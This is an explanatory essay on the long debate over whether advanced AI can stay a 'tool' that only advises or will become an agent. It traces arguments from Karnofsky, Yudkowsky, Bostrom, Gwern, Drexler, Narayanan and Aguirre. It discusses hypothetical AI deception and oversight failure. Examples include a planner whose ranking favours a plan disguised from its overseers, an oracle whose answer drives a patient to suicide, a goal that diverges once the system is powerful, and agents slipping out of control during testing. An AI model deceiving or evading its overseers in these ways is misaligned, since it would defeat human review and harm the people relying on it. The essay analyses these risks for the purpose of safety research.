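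In a 2012 academic paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky complained that people pictured an oracle as a confined agent, and cited this paper as one example. He found a similar assumption in a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which many people had recommended to him as proof that advanced AI would have goals. Omohundro's introduction defined artificial intelligence as something that has goals and acts to achieve them, so the paper could hardly show that AI must work that way.

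### The program in the email

Karnofsky had first worked out his alternative in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype and supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a phone call of 10 May 2011 and six weeks of emails that followed it. (Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was also on the call, and suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" were too vague to apply to whatever people eventually built.)

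Tallinn said that the difficulty with an oracle is making sure that working out the answer is itself safe. Karnofsky couldn't see why it wouldn't be, and on 18 May he wrote out the sort of program he had in mind, which he called a Google Maps AGI. With the names simplified, it runs as follows:

```
score = scoring_rule(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
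    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Suppose that the user asks for the quickest way to the airport.

1. The first line turns the request into a scoring rule, under which fewer minutes mean a higher score. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does.
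2. The second line takes possible actions one at a time from a fixed list. Here the actions are routes.
3. The third predicts what would happen if the user took that route, using a fixed body of data too large for any person to take in.
4. The fourth scores the prediction.
5. The next three lines compare the score with the best so far. If the new route wins, the program stores it and its score. When the list runs out, the stored route is the best one.
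6. The last line displays that route. Karnofsky wanted it to break the action into parts and show the predicted effects of each, so that the user could look at them and change the request.

To make this program an agent, a programmer need only replace `report` with an instruction to carry out the action.

Karnofsky pointed out that only `predict` had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers, and asked Tallinn which line worried him. Tallinn named `predict`. He asked what such a machine would do with a very hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, if parts of the machine were working towards an answer and it knew the laws of physics better than its makers did. He had mentioned on the phone a machine that turns the whole planet into computing equipment to get its answer. Karnofsky replied that prediction is just calculation. People imagine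 the results of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't do the same with fixed data on its existing hardware.

By then, the two had agreed to suppose that the program could outdo the best human teams at every intellectual task. Tallinn objected that this made `predict` "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath it. He was right that even if no line of the outline acts on the world, the outline doesn't show what happens inside `predict`, which contains all the program's intelligence. But he didn't explain how a calculation with fixed inputs would come to act on the world. Their underlying disagreement was about who had the burden of proof.

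Tallinn's other worry applied whatever was inside `predict`. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next and then does it. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that turning the tool into an agent this way was "probably though not definitely" easy, but he did not think that anyone sensible would do it or that a greedy owner would need to. He wrote that if he had such a machine, he would pursue superweapons and medical advances directly.

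The person who made tool AI famous never thought it was harmless. In one email he called his own design "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He thought it would be safe only with well-meaning users who let other people check them.

By the end of their exchange, Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%, because it required the first AGI to be a tool AI, to have no side effects, and never to be used to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. He thought their remaining disagreement was less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would behave.

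### Objection 2

In May 2012 Karnofsky published his full critique on LessWrong, the forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. His first objection was that even a "Friendly" machine would probably be a disaster. He put the chance above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

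The second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His preference for tools followed from the first objection. He argued that people can run a tool, look at what it recommends, find the mistake and adjust the program before anything happens in the world. They could even ask it to help work out safe goals for a later agent. On this reading, his case depends at least as much on the claim that people can oversee a tool as on any claim about what machines are.

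He also claimed that a tool has no goals. In the emails he had called his program a form of oracle, but now he insisted that a tool was different, even from an oracle carefully designed to want to be helpful. He argued that a tool's instructions were to calculate and then display the results, so it was a "category error" to say that it wanted something, and there was no reason to expect it to trick anybody.

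He thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, because nearly all software worked that way or could. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could show its candidate answers with a score for each instead of speaking one of them. He expected three replies:

- *An AGI will come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that process produces an agent.* Karnofsky doubted both halves. A tool could go through a set number of improvements and stop, still a tool.
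- *A tool has to gather data, which is a kind of action.* It could work with the data it had and recommend gathering more, and people could relax their review of its requests once it had proved reliable.
- *Somebody will build an agent to get ahead of rivals.* Anyone that reckless, he answered, would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people.

The last answer is a fair argument against donating to the institute but a weak defence of tool AI, because anyone who gives it concedes that the design protects people only while everyone able to build an agent chooses not to or is stopped.

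### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that summer in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that a programmer still has to turn into mathematics.

The second line of the program is unrealistic because no real planner goes through every possible action, just as Google Maps doesn't go through every route. A practical program uses a rule of thumb, such as the straight-line distance left to travel, to decide what to look at first, and faster versions don't guarantee the best answer. The result therefore depends on both the user's goal and which answers the search finds easily. On a drive to the airport, this might add a few minutes. If the request is to cure a disease, the search may produce a plan that scores well but has features nobody would have accepted.

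Yudkowsky also argued that `predict` could not be a simple procedure copied from the brain and run faster, as Karnofsky had suggested. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about thirty years, and a good deal of new mathematics and computing, to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. Nobody can do that with the brain's ordinary planning. A machine that planned better than humanity would have to do original research of this kind, including writing and running its own programs. A commenter added that such a system would be much more useful, and potentially much more dangerous, than a chess program with a fixed method of search. On this argument, the search itself is the dangerous part, because the open-ended invention that people fear in agents would happen before the program displayed anything.

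A person then has to check the result. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible games. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. Wiener had feared that people would understand a machine's decision too late, and here they might not understand it at all. One reply is that a laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells without anyone following the reasoning. That works for plans people can try on a small scale, but not for a plan they can carry out only once.

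A designer might respond by requiring answers that people can understand. But then the program has to predict what its words will do to the reader, and choose them accordingly. Compare three instructions:

- *Agent:* carry out the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.
- *Tool:* display the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.
- *Tool that must make itself understood:* display the message whose predicted effect on the reader scores highest.

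The last has the same form as the first, with talking as the action. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient believes it and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was accurate. If the designer rewards good results instead of accurate beliefs, the machine may do better by saying something false that leads the patient to the right choice.

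Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software normally advises. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for the user's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People let software act when waiting for a human isn't worth the delay. These examples are good evidence of what customers want, and they count against the design claim. But engineers had tested those programs at length and knew what they did, which was Karnofsky's condition for letting a program act.

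His remaining points were about the institute. He argued that it hadn't been negligent in overlooking tool AI, since the idea hadn't been the obvious answer to Turing's colleague Good or to other well-known people who had thought about the subject. He also argued that a planner and an agent would be so similar inside that a team building either would need the same specialists, just as someone who forecasts orange sales can also forecast banana sales.

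### Defining the words without using them

In the thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, one commenter asked for definitions of the two words that used neither. The thread began with the suggestion that an agent has its own goals and a tool has somebody else's. The person who suggested this immediately saw the problem that a machine ordered to reach a goal will do the same thing as a machine programmed with that goal. (Samuel had used that fact as reassurance, by calling a machine's intentions its programmer's.) Most people in the thread preferred Karnofsky's version, in which both make a plan but only the agent carries it out.

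Viliam_Bur told the story of the patient to show that this doesn't work either, since telling someone something is also an act. The best reply was that a tool would normally compute its answer first and then, separately, how to present it. It would produce the fatal forecast only if somebody had programmed it to optimise the two together. Another commenter wasn't sure, because a machine that predicts everything has plenty of data about its own effects and might take them into account like any other fact about the world. Someone suggested asking it to predict what would happen if nobody ever read the prediction, though a clever enough machine might predict that people would ask again.

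In 2012 it was reasonable to say that somebody would have to build this behaviour into a hand-written program on purpose, but that is less reasonable for a learned system. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding the answers that people like, so the effect on the reader is part of the score from the beginning, and nobody has to write the line that Viliam_Bur's critic thought a programmer would leave out.

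Another proposal, in a comment on Karnofsky's original post, was to contrast "tool" with "independent" instead of "agent". On this view, current software is safe because its scope is limited, people evaluate its output, and there are many other actors around it. The machine to worry about is one that is no longer subject to any of these constraints. Independence describes a machine's situation rather than its design, which makes it easier to see how a tool could stop being one without anybody changing its code, for instance if the people evaluating its output stopped reading it.

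### Can people read what the machine is thinking?

Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise by applying his idea to AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would be unable to carry it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe.

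Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing to print, because AIXI predicts its next inputs by combining an enormous number of possible programs, and nothing connects the contents of those programs to things that people have words for. He also thought that answering a question about a plan's effects was harder than it sounded. Suppose a plan rescues a grandmother from a burning house but destroys her music collection. The machine would never finish listing every effect, and it may leave this one out if it has no information that people care about music. To describe the effects that matter, it needs a model of what the user values, which is much of the problem that tool AI was supposed to avoid.

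Karnofsky answered that software developers deal with such things all the time. He could read the map in Google Maps without understanding the calculations behind it. Yudkowsky countered with the program that had won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 different algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing why and had used them to improve it, but neither man checked. Yudkowsky called this style of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison, though he had just argued that way himself.

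### Who conceded what

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, made the first concession. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's critique, he agreed that the institute's published writing had not clearly answered the point about tools. In a longer reply in July 2012, he accepted that a team working on safe AI might well use tool AI in its research. He noted that Karnofsky had avoided the common mistake of thinking that tools would solve the whole problem, since even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had made much the same point about races for power. Both saw the danger, but Muehlhauser concluded that people needed a theory of safe agents, while Karnofsky concluded that they needed to stop the seventh team.

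In the thread about definitions, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents. He rejected only the idea that the mathematics gets much easier when an AI is called a "tool". He allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right thing to build. Karnofsky came to find it plausible that advanced AI would need a very different approach from normal software, but still wanted to know why that favoured proofs over experiments.

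The argument continued in October 2013, when Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky described an AI that aims to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it stops making people happy. Its goal never changed, but the programmers had misread it. Steinhardt and Amodei found it strange that anyone would build a machine with such a crude goal, and thought one so brittle would probably fail long before it became dangerous. If Yudkowsky was right, testing and correcting a tool would show how it behaves now but not how a stronger version would, and Karnofsky's main reason for preferring tools would be much weaker.

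### Bostrom's four classes and Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky that a book Bostrom was writing divided AI systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns. When the book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also discussed a fourth class, tools.

| Class | What it does |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next |
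| Sovereign | Acts in the world on an open-ended mandate |
| Tool | Does its work without having been designed to pursue goals |

The first three differ in how much the machine may do. The fourth is about whether it has goals, so a question-answering program could be an oracle or a tool depending on how it works inside. Bostrom accepted that ordinary software is safe enough in this respect. But he argued, as Yudkowsky had, that a powerful search for solutions can find ones that nobody intended, and that the search might begin to behave like an agent. He thought that if this was likely, it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to create one by accident.

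The reception of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind. In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. His reasons are in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of a strong argument against it, and his best guess was that the argument involved the distinction between tools and agents. After the book appeared, he didn't see a single AI researcher use that distinction against it. The experts had mostly not thought about the subject and had no secret rebuttal.

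That is a reason to trust experts' silence less, but his technical reasons bear more directly on whether tool AI would work. He had learned about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, and thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also now thought that deep learning, the training of large layered networks, made it extremely hard to see why a program does what it does. On that point he now mostly agreed with Yudkowsky. In 2012 he had thought both problems were possible but unlikely. He did not give up on tools entirely, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

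*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum post of April 2023, revisited the forecast that advanced AI would be a tool by default. One respondent thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because chatbots were far more general than the supporters of tool AI had expected and far less like agents than the institute had expected. The forecast looked rather good at the time, but developers have since put the same kind of model into the loop that turns it into an agent, as Tallinn had said somebody would. Armstrong's post "Tools want to become agents" and an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen both take a side on whether developers were bound to do this.

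### Rodney Brooks and the other meaning of "tool"

A few months after *Superintelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the word "tool" in a different sense in a much more widely read argument, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). His company, Rethink Robotics, published it first, and Robohub republished it. Brooks told people to relax and thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

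Brooks argued that recent progress had been narrow, in sorting inputs into classes. A network might learn to pick out cats in videos without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He said nothing in deep learning gave a machine intent or "any overarching goals". To be evil towards people, he argued, a machine would need intentions, an understanding of human motives, and hands or tools good enough to beat ours. He compared building such a machine to the long effort to make a winged aircraft land on a branch as a bird does, which took mathematical insight and not just faster computers. He wrote that with spectacular luck, there might be AI with the intentions of a lizard in 30 years.

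This is the no-goals claim. Brooks didn't believe that anyone could build AI as an agent, so he wasn't proposing to build it as a tool instead. His favourite example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his earlier company, iRobot. It comes out on a schedule, finds its way around the furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, all without anyone's approval. Brooks said that it had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world, and that it didn't know that people or houses exist. The Roomba is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though a harmless one, while Karnofsky's own planner, which could tell its owner how to build superweapons, is a tool. So neither man's definition matches the contrast in Brooks's title.

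The press repeated the claim in the essay's title. The Robot Report introduced a video of Brooks by saying that he considered AI more of a tool than a threat, and quoted him as saying that AI systems lacked "any intentionality" and were "very narrow tools". Motherboard praised the essay as an "internet suplex" against fear-mongering about robots that want to destroy us. Readers who had also heard of tool AI could easily have taken the two for one argument, in which AI is safe because it is a tool. But Brooks was making a forecast, which would no longer reassure anyone if machines became more capable. Karnofsky was recommending a way to build those more capable machines, which would help only if developers followed it. He had added to the confusion by using the way existing software works as evidence of what a machine cleverer than any person would be like.

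Brooks's essay also failed to answer Yudkowsky in one respect. The machines in Yudkowsky's examples are dangerous because they follow a badly chosen score, and showing that machines can't hate people doesn't address that danger. The machine that tells the patient to expect death, for example, has no ill will toward the patient.

Brooks based his timescale on a study by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, published by MIRI itself, of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and people tended to say that it was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows. In a LessWrong thread, *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, someone asked whether that was a fair summary of the report and was told "Yeah." Another reader found Brooks a little glib but agreed with most of what he wrote. But if Brooks was right, he didn't know that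 it would take centuries either. Several of the abilities he listed as missing arrived within about ten years. For example, a language model can now explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and what would follow if it weren't.

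## Arguments about whether tools turn into agents

Karnofsky accepted in 2011 that changing one line of code could probably turn his planner into an agent, but he thought sensible people would choose not to do it. Later writers have argued about how much of a choice they would have.

### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, one of the Oxford authors of the paper on controlling oracles, made a short argument in *Tools want to become agents*:

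1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, using only the money, energy and influence that person has.
2. The best plan is the one that makes the most effective use of these resources.
3. One of the resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else available.
4. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The cleverer the AI, the better this plan is.

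Suppose a hospital manager asks for a way to cut waiting times. The tool could suggest a new rota. It could also suggest that the hospital connect it to the booking system and let it move appointments around all day. If the tool is good at this, the second plan is better, and there is nothing sinister about it. Armstrong added that a less explicit plan might make the tool an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it suggests.

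A commenter objected that a machine able to plan its own conversion into an agent "already is an agent by definition". The reply was that the machine could simply be ranking plans, and that the top one happens to mention the machine's own software. The reply is right by Karnofsky's definition, since the machine has only displayed a plan and a person still has to carry it out. The objection is right if an agent is anything that searches freely for ways to reach a goal and treats itself as one of the means. But then the dispute is about the meaning of "agent", and the hospital manager faces the same decision under either definition.

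The argument that tools turn into agents depends largely on which plans the machine considers. Google Maps will never suggest that its user put it in charge of the roads, because it only compares routes. One commenter pointed out that a person who asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the way to Timbuktu. Another answered that Google's engineers had narrowed the search by hand, and that narrowing it safely is the hard part. So the argument applies to a planner that considers anything that might work, but not to one limited to a short list of permitted actions. Karnofsky wanted the first kind for medicine and other hard problems.

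Armstrong's argument also has a more alarming version, in which the tool hides what it is proposing. Whether that follows depends on how the tool scores its plans. Here are three plans with made-up numbers:

| Plan | Chance that people accept it | Chance that it works if they do | Chance that it happens and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tool an agent, openly described | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Make the tool an agent, disguised as something else | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
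| New rota | 80% | 60% | 48% |

A tool that ranks plans by the last column will put the disguised plan first, even though nobody programmed it to deceive and it has no goal of escaping. If it ranks by the middle column, the disguise gives no advantage, because the two versions tie at 95%. The tool still recommends becoming an agent, but the ranking doesn't reward concealing the recommendation, so the manager can read it and refuse. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that a designer can optimise advice for its results if people follow it, without optimising it to make people follow it. He adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

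The defence of Armstrong's argument in the comments claimed only that the conclusion is certainly true of a toy example, and that working out how far it extends to real systems would take much longer. A commenter also pointed out that agents are harder to predict than tools, even for another AI, so a careful planner might recommend building more tools. In any case, owners who already have reasons to turn a tool into an agent don't need a machine to suggest it.

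### What a human approval costs

The best-known argument that people have reasons to turn tools into agents is the writer Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Half of the argument is economic. As other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step increasingly determines how much gets done, and if a person is involved, that step is usually theirs.

Suppose that a firm's software prepares refunds. It takes 6 seconds over each one, and then an employee spends 54 seconds checking it before any money goes out:

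refunds per hour = 3,600 ÷ (machine seconds + human seconds)

Now suppose that the firm buys a version that works ten times faster.

| | Machine time | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 seconds | 60 an hour | 600 an hour |
| New version | 0.6 seconds | 66 an hour | 6,000 an hour |

The new version raises output by about 10% for a firm that keeps the check and by 900% for a firm that drops it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where the system can never run more than twice as fast if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision.

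Trading is an extreme case, though, because each decision has to come within a fraction of a second. The refund firm can hire more people. Nine employees checking refunds in parallel can keep up with software that prepares 600 an hour, and 90 can keep up with 6,000. At $30 an hour, each check costs 45 cents. If one refund in 1,000 contains a $1,000 mistake that the employee would catch, the check saves an average of $1, so it is worth paying for. If better software makes that mistake only once in 10,000 refunds, the check saves an average of 10 cents, and the firm has a reason to drop it.

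So the economic argument shows only that firms gain by removing people when speed matters a great deal, or when mistakes have become rare and cheap enough. A firm also counts only the losses it has to pay for. If the customer bears the cost of a wrong refund, the firm may drop a check that was worth keeping, so the pressure to remove people depends partly on liability law.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of very bad outcomes may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. He argues that people want to arrive without driving, and that good directions are only a substitute for that. He also argues that the person's contribution shrinks over time. In "advanced chess", which teams of people and programs play, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing,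 and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings.

Chess suits Gwern's argument because, like Wiener's checkers, it has a clear winner. People in a hospital also have to decide what counts as a good result, and a program that is better at reaching a set goal doesn't make that decision for them.

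*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) disputes the idea that AI has an inner logic that favours automation. Gabriel Unger is an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that developers can also build systems that make people, or teams of people and models, better at their work, and that research neglects this partly because of the culture of computer science and partly because of economic incentives. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that agents are inevitable, but a weaker one to Gwern, whose argument is about those same incentives.

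### When choosing is acting

In the other half of his essay, Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, because a system learns and thinks better when it can choose what to do.

Suppose a program has to find the highest price customers will pay for a seat, somewhere between £0 and £100, and all customers have the same limit. If it learns from prices that someone else picked at random, it needs on the order of 100 of them to locate the limit to within about £1. If it can choose the prices, it tries £50 first, then £75 if the customer buys or £25 if not. Each trial halves the range, so seven are enough. In such cases, the number of examples needed for an error of size ε is proportional to 1/ε when they are picked at random and to log(1/ε) when the program chooses them, so the advantage of choosing grows as the task requires more precision.

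Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning:

- While it computes an answer, a network can decide which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to continue.
- During training, a program can select the most useful examples or adjust the size of each step.
- Before training, a program can design the network.
- After all this, a system can try things in the world and learn from the results.

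AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, shows what the last of these can add. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, and became about as good as a professional. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which took it to positions that the records didn't contain. Gwern also argues that fixed records lack some of the examples that matter for safety. Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so a tool trained on what experts do may never have seen one, and may respond foolishly when something unusual happens.

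The essay offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when it should refrain from acting. It also shows only that the agent has the option to refrain, so a firm may reasonably prefer a machine that can't spend money to one that has learned not to, even if they give equally good advice.

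The main weakness of the technical half is that it uses "action" for very different things. Modern language models all choose which words in their input to concentrate on, but that doesn't let them book a flight. If the prices in the example above are already in a file, a program can choose which of them to look at without affecting anyone, whereas it acts on the world if it has to quote each price to a customer. Gwern reasonably denies that there is a sharp boundary between the two kinds of action, but people can restrict the second kind without one. The argument shows that intelligent systems have to make choices, but not that they have to make them outside the computer, although some questions can't be answered any other way.

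GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, complicated the argument. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, which made it a tool by Gwern's own definition. Gwern writes that tools behaving like agents had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents. Much of what people write describes someone pursuing a goal, so a model that continues such text has to predict what that person would do next. In a 2021 discussion of how well Karnofsky's critique had aged, Gwern said that such models had made the line between tools and agents very slippery. Agency now looked like something that would develop by default in any capable system, without engineers having to add it.

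This supports the essay's title but undermines the technical half of its argument. GPT-3 was more widely capable than the agents of its day, even though it didn't choose its data or try anything out.

### Drexler's services

Drexler's report contains the most detailed case that AI could become extremely capable and remain mostly a collection of tools. He imagines a very large number of systems that each do a particular job, rather than one machine that can do everything, and calls this "comprehensive AI services". Some of these systems would design and train new ones, so AI could improve itself faster and faster without any single machine rewriting its own code.

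Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler's report gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might translate between hundreds of languages and handle puns in several of them at once but would still be a translation app. Drexler's reason is that developers judge each system on a task with limits on its time and resources, and taking over a power station doesn't help to translate a page in two seconds. A system optimized to use few resources may even lose abilities it doesn't need. Drexler points out that a program can beat the world's best Go players without representing the fact that it is playing a game.

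Drexler includes agents, such as self-driving cars, among the services, but he rejects the idea that general intelligence has to come as a single agent with goals of its own. He also answers the argument about speed. Some tactical decisions, such as how to respond to an attack on a computer network, may be too fast for people, but he argues that people could still make the strategic choices slowly, from a list of excellent options. In the refund firm, people would set the rules and the spending limits while the software issued the refunds. This would keep much of the speed, but it would change what oversight means, because nobody would approve individual payments any more.

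Drexler thinks somebody will probably build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevent it. A world with comprehensive services could build one easily, since building AI systems would be one of the services. He also worries that separate services might interact in ways that make the whole behave like an agent, and he says there is no clear line between agents and other systems. He hopes dangerous agents will arrive only after people have very capable services to defend themselves with.

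Drexler's claim about the order of events is the most vulnerable part of his report. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed it with him several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but that he doubted many of the conclusions. Drexler had expected separate systems for different tasks, but within a few years developers had produced single models that could translate, write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions. Drexler later acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also noted that people were still using these models for one limited task at a time, so AI was still providing distinct services, even though many of them came from a single system.

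### Prediction at the bottom, agency on top

The success of language models suggests a different defence of tools. Such a model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, during which it takes no actions and gains nothing from the result. The parts that make it an agent, some further training and the loop of software around the model, are comparatively small. If the intelligence comes from prediction and the agency from these additions, people could keep the intelligence and control the agency by reading the model's requests, limiting its permissions or removing the loop altogether.

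*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) adds a reason why people find this hard to believe. Their intuitions about intelligence come from the intelligences they have known, all of which are products of biological evolution. Animals have to look after themselves to survive, so their knowledge comes with desires. A text predictor can acquire a great deal of knowledge without ever having had to look after itself.

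This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is impossible without goals. But a thin layer is also easy to add, as Tallinn had pointed out in 2011, and it may not stay thin. If developers reward a model for completing long tasks, the habits that help it do so become part of the same weights that hold its knowledge, and deleting the loop won't remove them. AlphaGo's self-play is an early example of a second stage of training that changed the whole system. Arguments can't settle how thick the layer has become in a particular model.

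### Control that comes from outside

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much less weight on what happens inside the system. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called AI a tool that people can and should control, and argued that controlling it requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. In the meantime, they expected controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. They considered the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent.

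That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, and that many of the limits on its power are, and should be, outside the system. For example, a booking agent that becomes twice as clever still can't spend more than the limit on the customer's card. If the important limits are external, a machine can't remove them by improving its own design, and it matters less whether it is technically a tool or an agent.

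One of the argument's two weak points is the step from slow effects to easy control. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the argument's policy conclusions may be right but calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". It objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technology. The objection is fair, since the decades cars took to spread are not the reason drivers can steer them.

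The other is the assumption that little can go wrong before deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor have since partly withdrawn. After AI companies lost control of some of their own agents during testing, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They still think that control can keep up with capability if people invest in it, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

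In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a new research organisation and say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had said that keeping control wouldn't take drastic intervention. The tone is very different, but adaptation and control aren't quite the same thing, since a society may need to change a great deal to adapt to a technology it controls perfectly well. The three now plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, though they report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that the best agents had written. They still think that people and organisations, more than the technology, will determine the speed of change, and they still treat alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its makers want, as only one defence among many.

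In 2026 they still say that people should keep AI under control. But while in 2025 they expected ordinary institutions to do this, they now say that those institutions need serious reform to continue doing it.

### Keeping AI a tool on purpose

Other people agree with Gwern about the pressure towards agents and conclude that governments have to resist it. The fullest proposal is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that a machine could replace people altogether if it combined autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre wants nobody to build such a machine until there is good reason to think it safe.

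Any system that lacks part of that combination can count as what he calls Tool AI, provided that people can control it. The essay's chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, lists its safest examples as a bidding program for auctions (autonomous but narrow), a small language model (general but weak), and AlphaGo. This definition is much broader than Karnofsky's, because it includes a bidding program that spends money without asking anyone. Aguirre's tools can take some actions on their own, but they need what he calls meaningful and guaranteed human control. People must make the important decisions, and where the system acts alone, somebody must be able to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure.

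He proposes to enforce this in several ways:

- Governments would require companies to measure and report the computing power they use, and would cap it for both training and operation. The makers of AI chips would build the caps into the hardware, which is feasible because there are only a few of them.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this.
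- The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone developed or released them.

The caps on computing are the easiest part to check, but they don't measure autonomy. Someone can quickly turn a chatbot below the limit into an agent by writing a program that runs the model in a loop. The caps also have to keep falling if researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Liability addresses the combination more directly, but it works only against developers a court can reach and who can pay.

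The ideal guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for instance that an operator can always shut a program down. Engineers can already write such proofs for short programs with simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for longer programs, such as the software that surrounds a model. But such a proof wouldn't solve Wiener's problem of knowing when to shut the program down.

Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without machines that replace researchers, and he considers this a real drawback. But he argues that people can wait and still get most of the benefits later, while a mistake might be permanent. He also accepts that tools can be dangerous, though in a different way from agents, much as a chainsaw differs from a pet tiger. He expects tool AI to bring fraud, manipulation and lost jobs.

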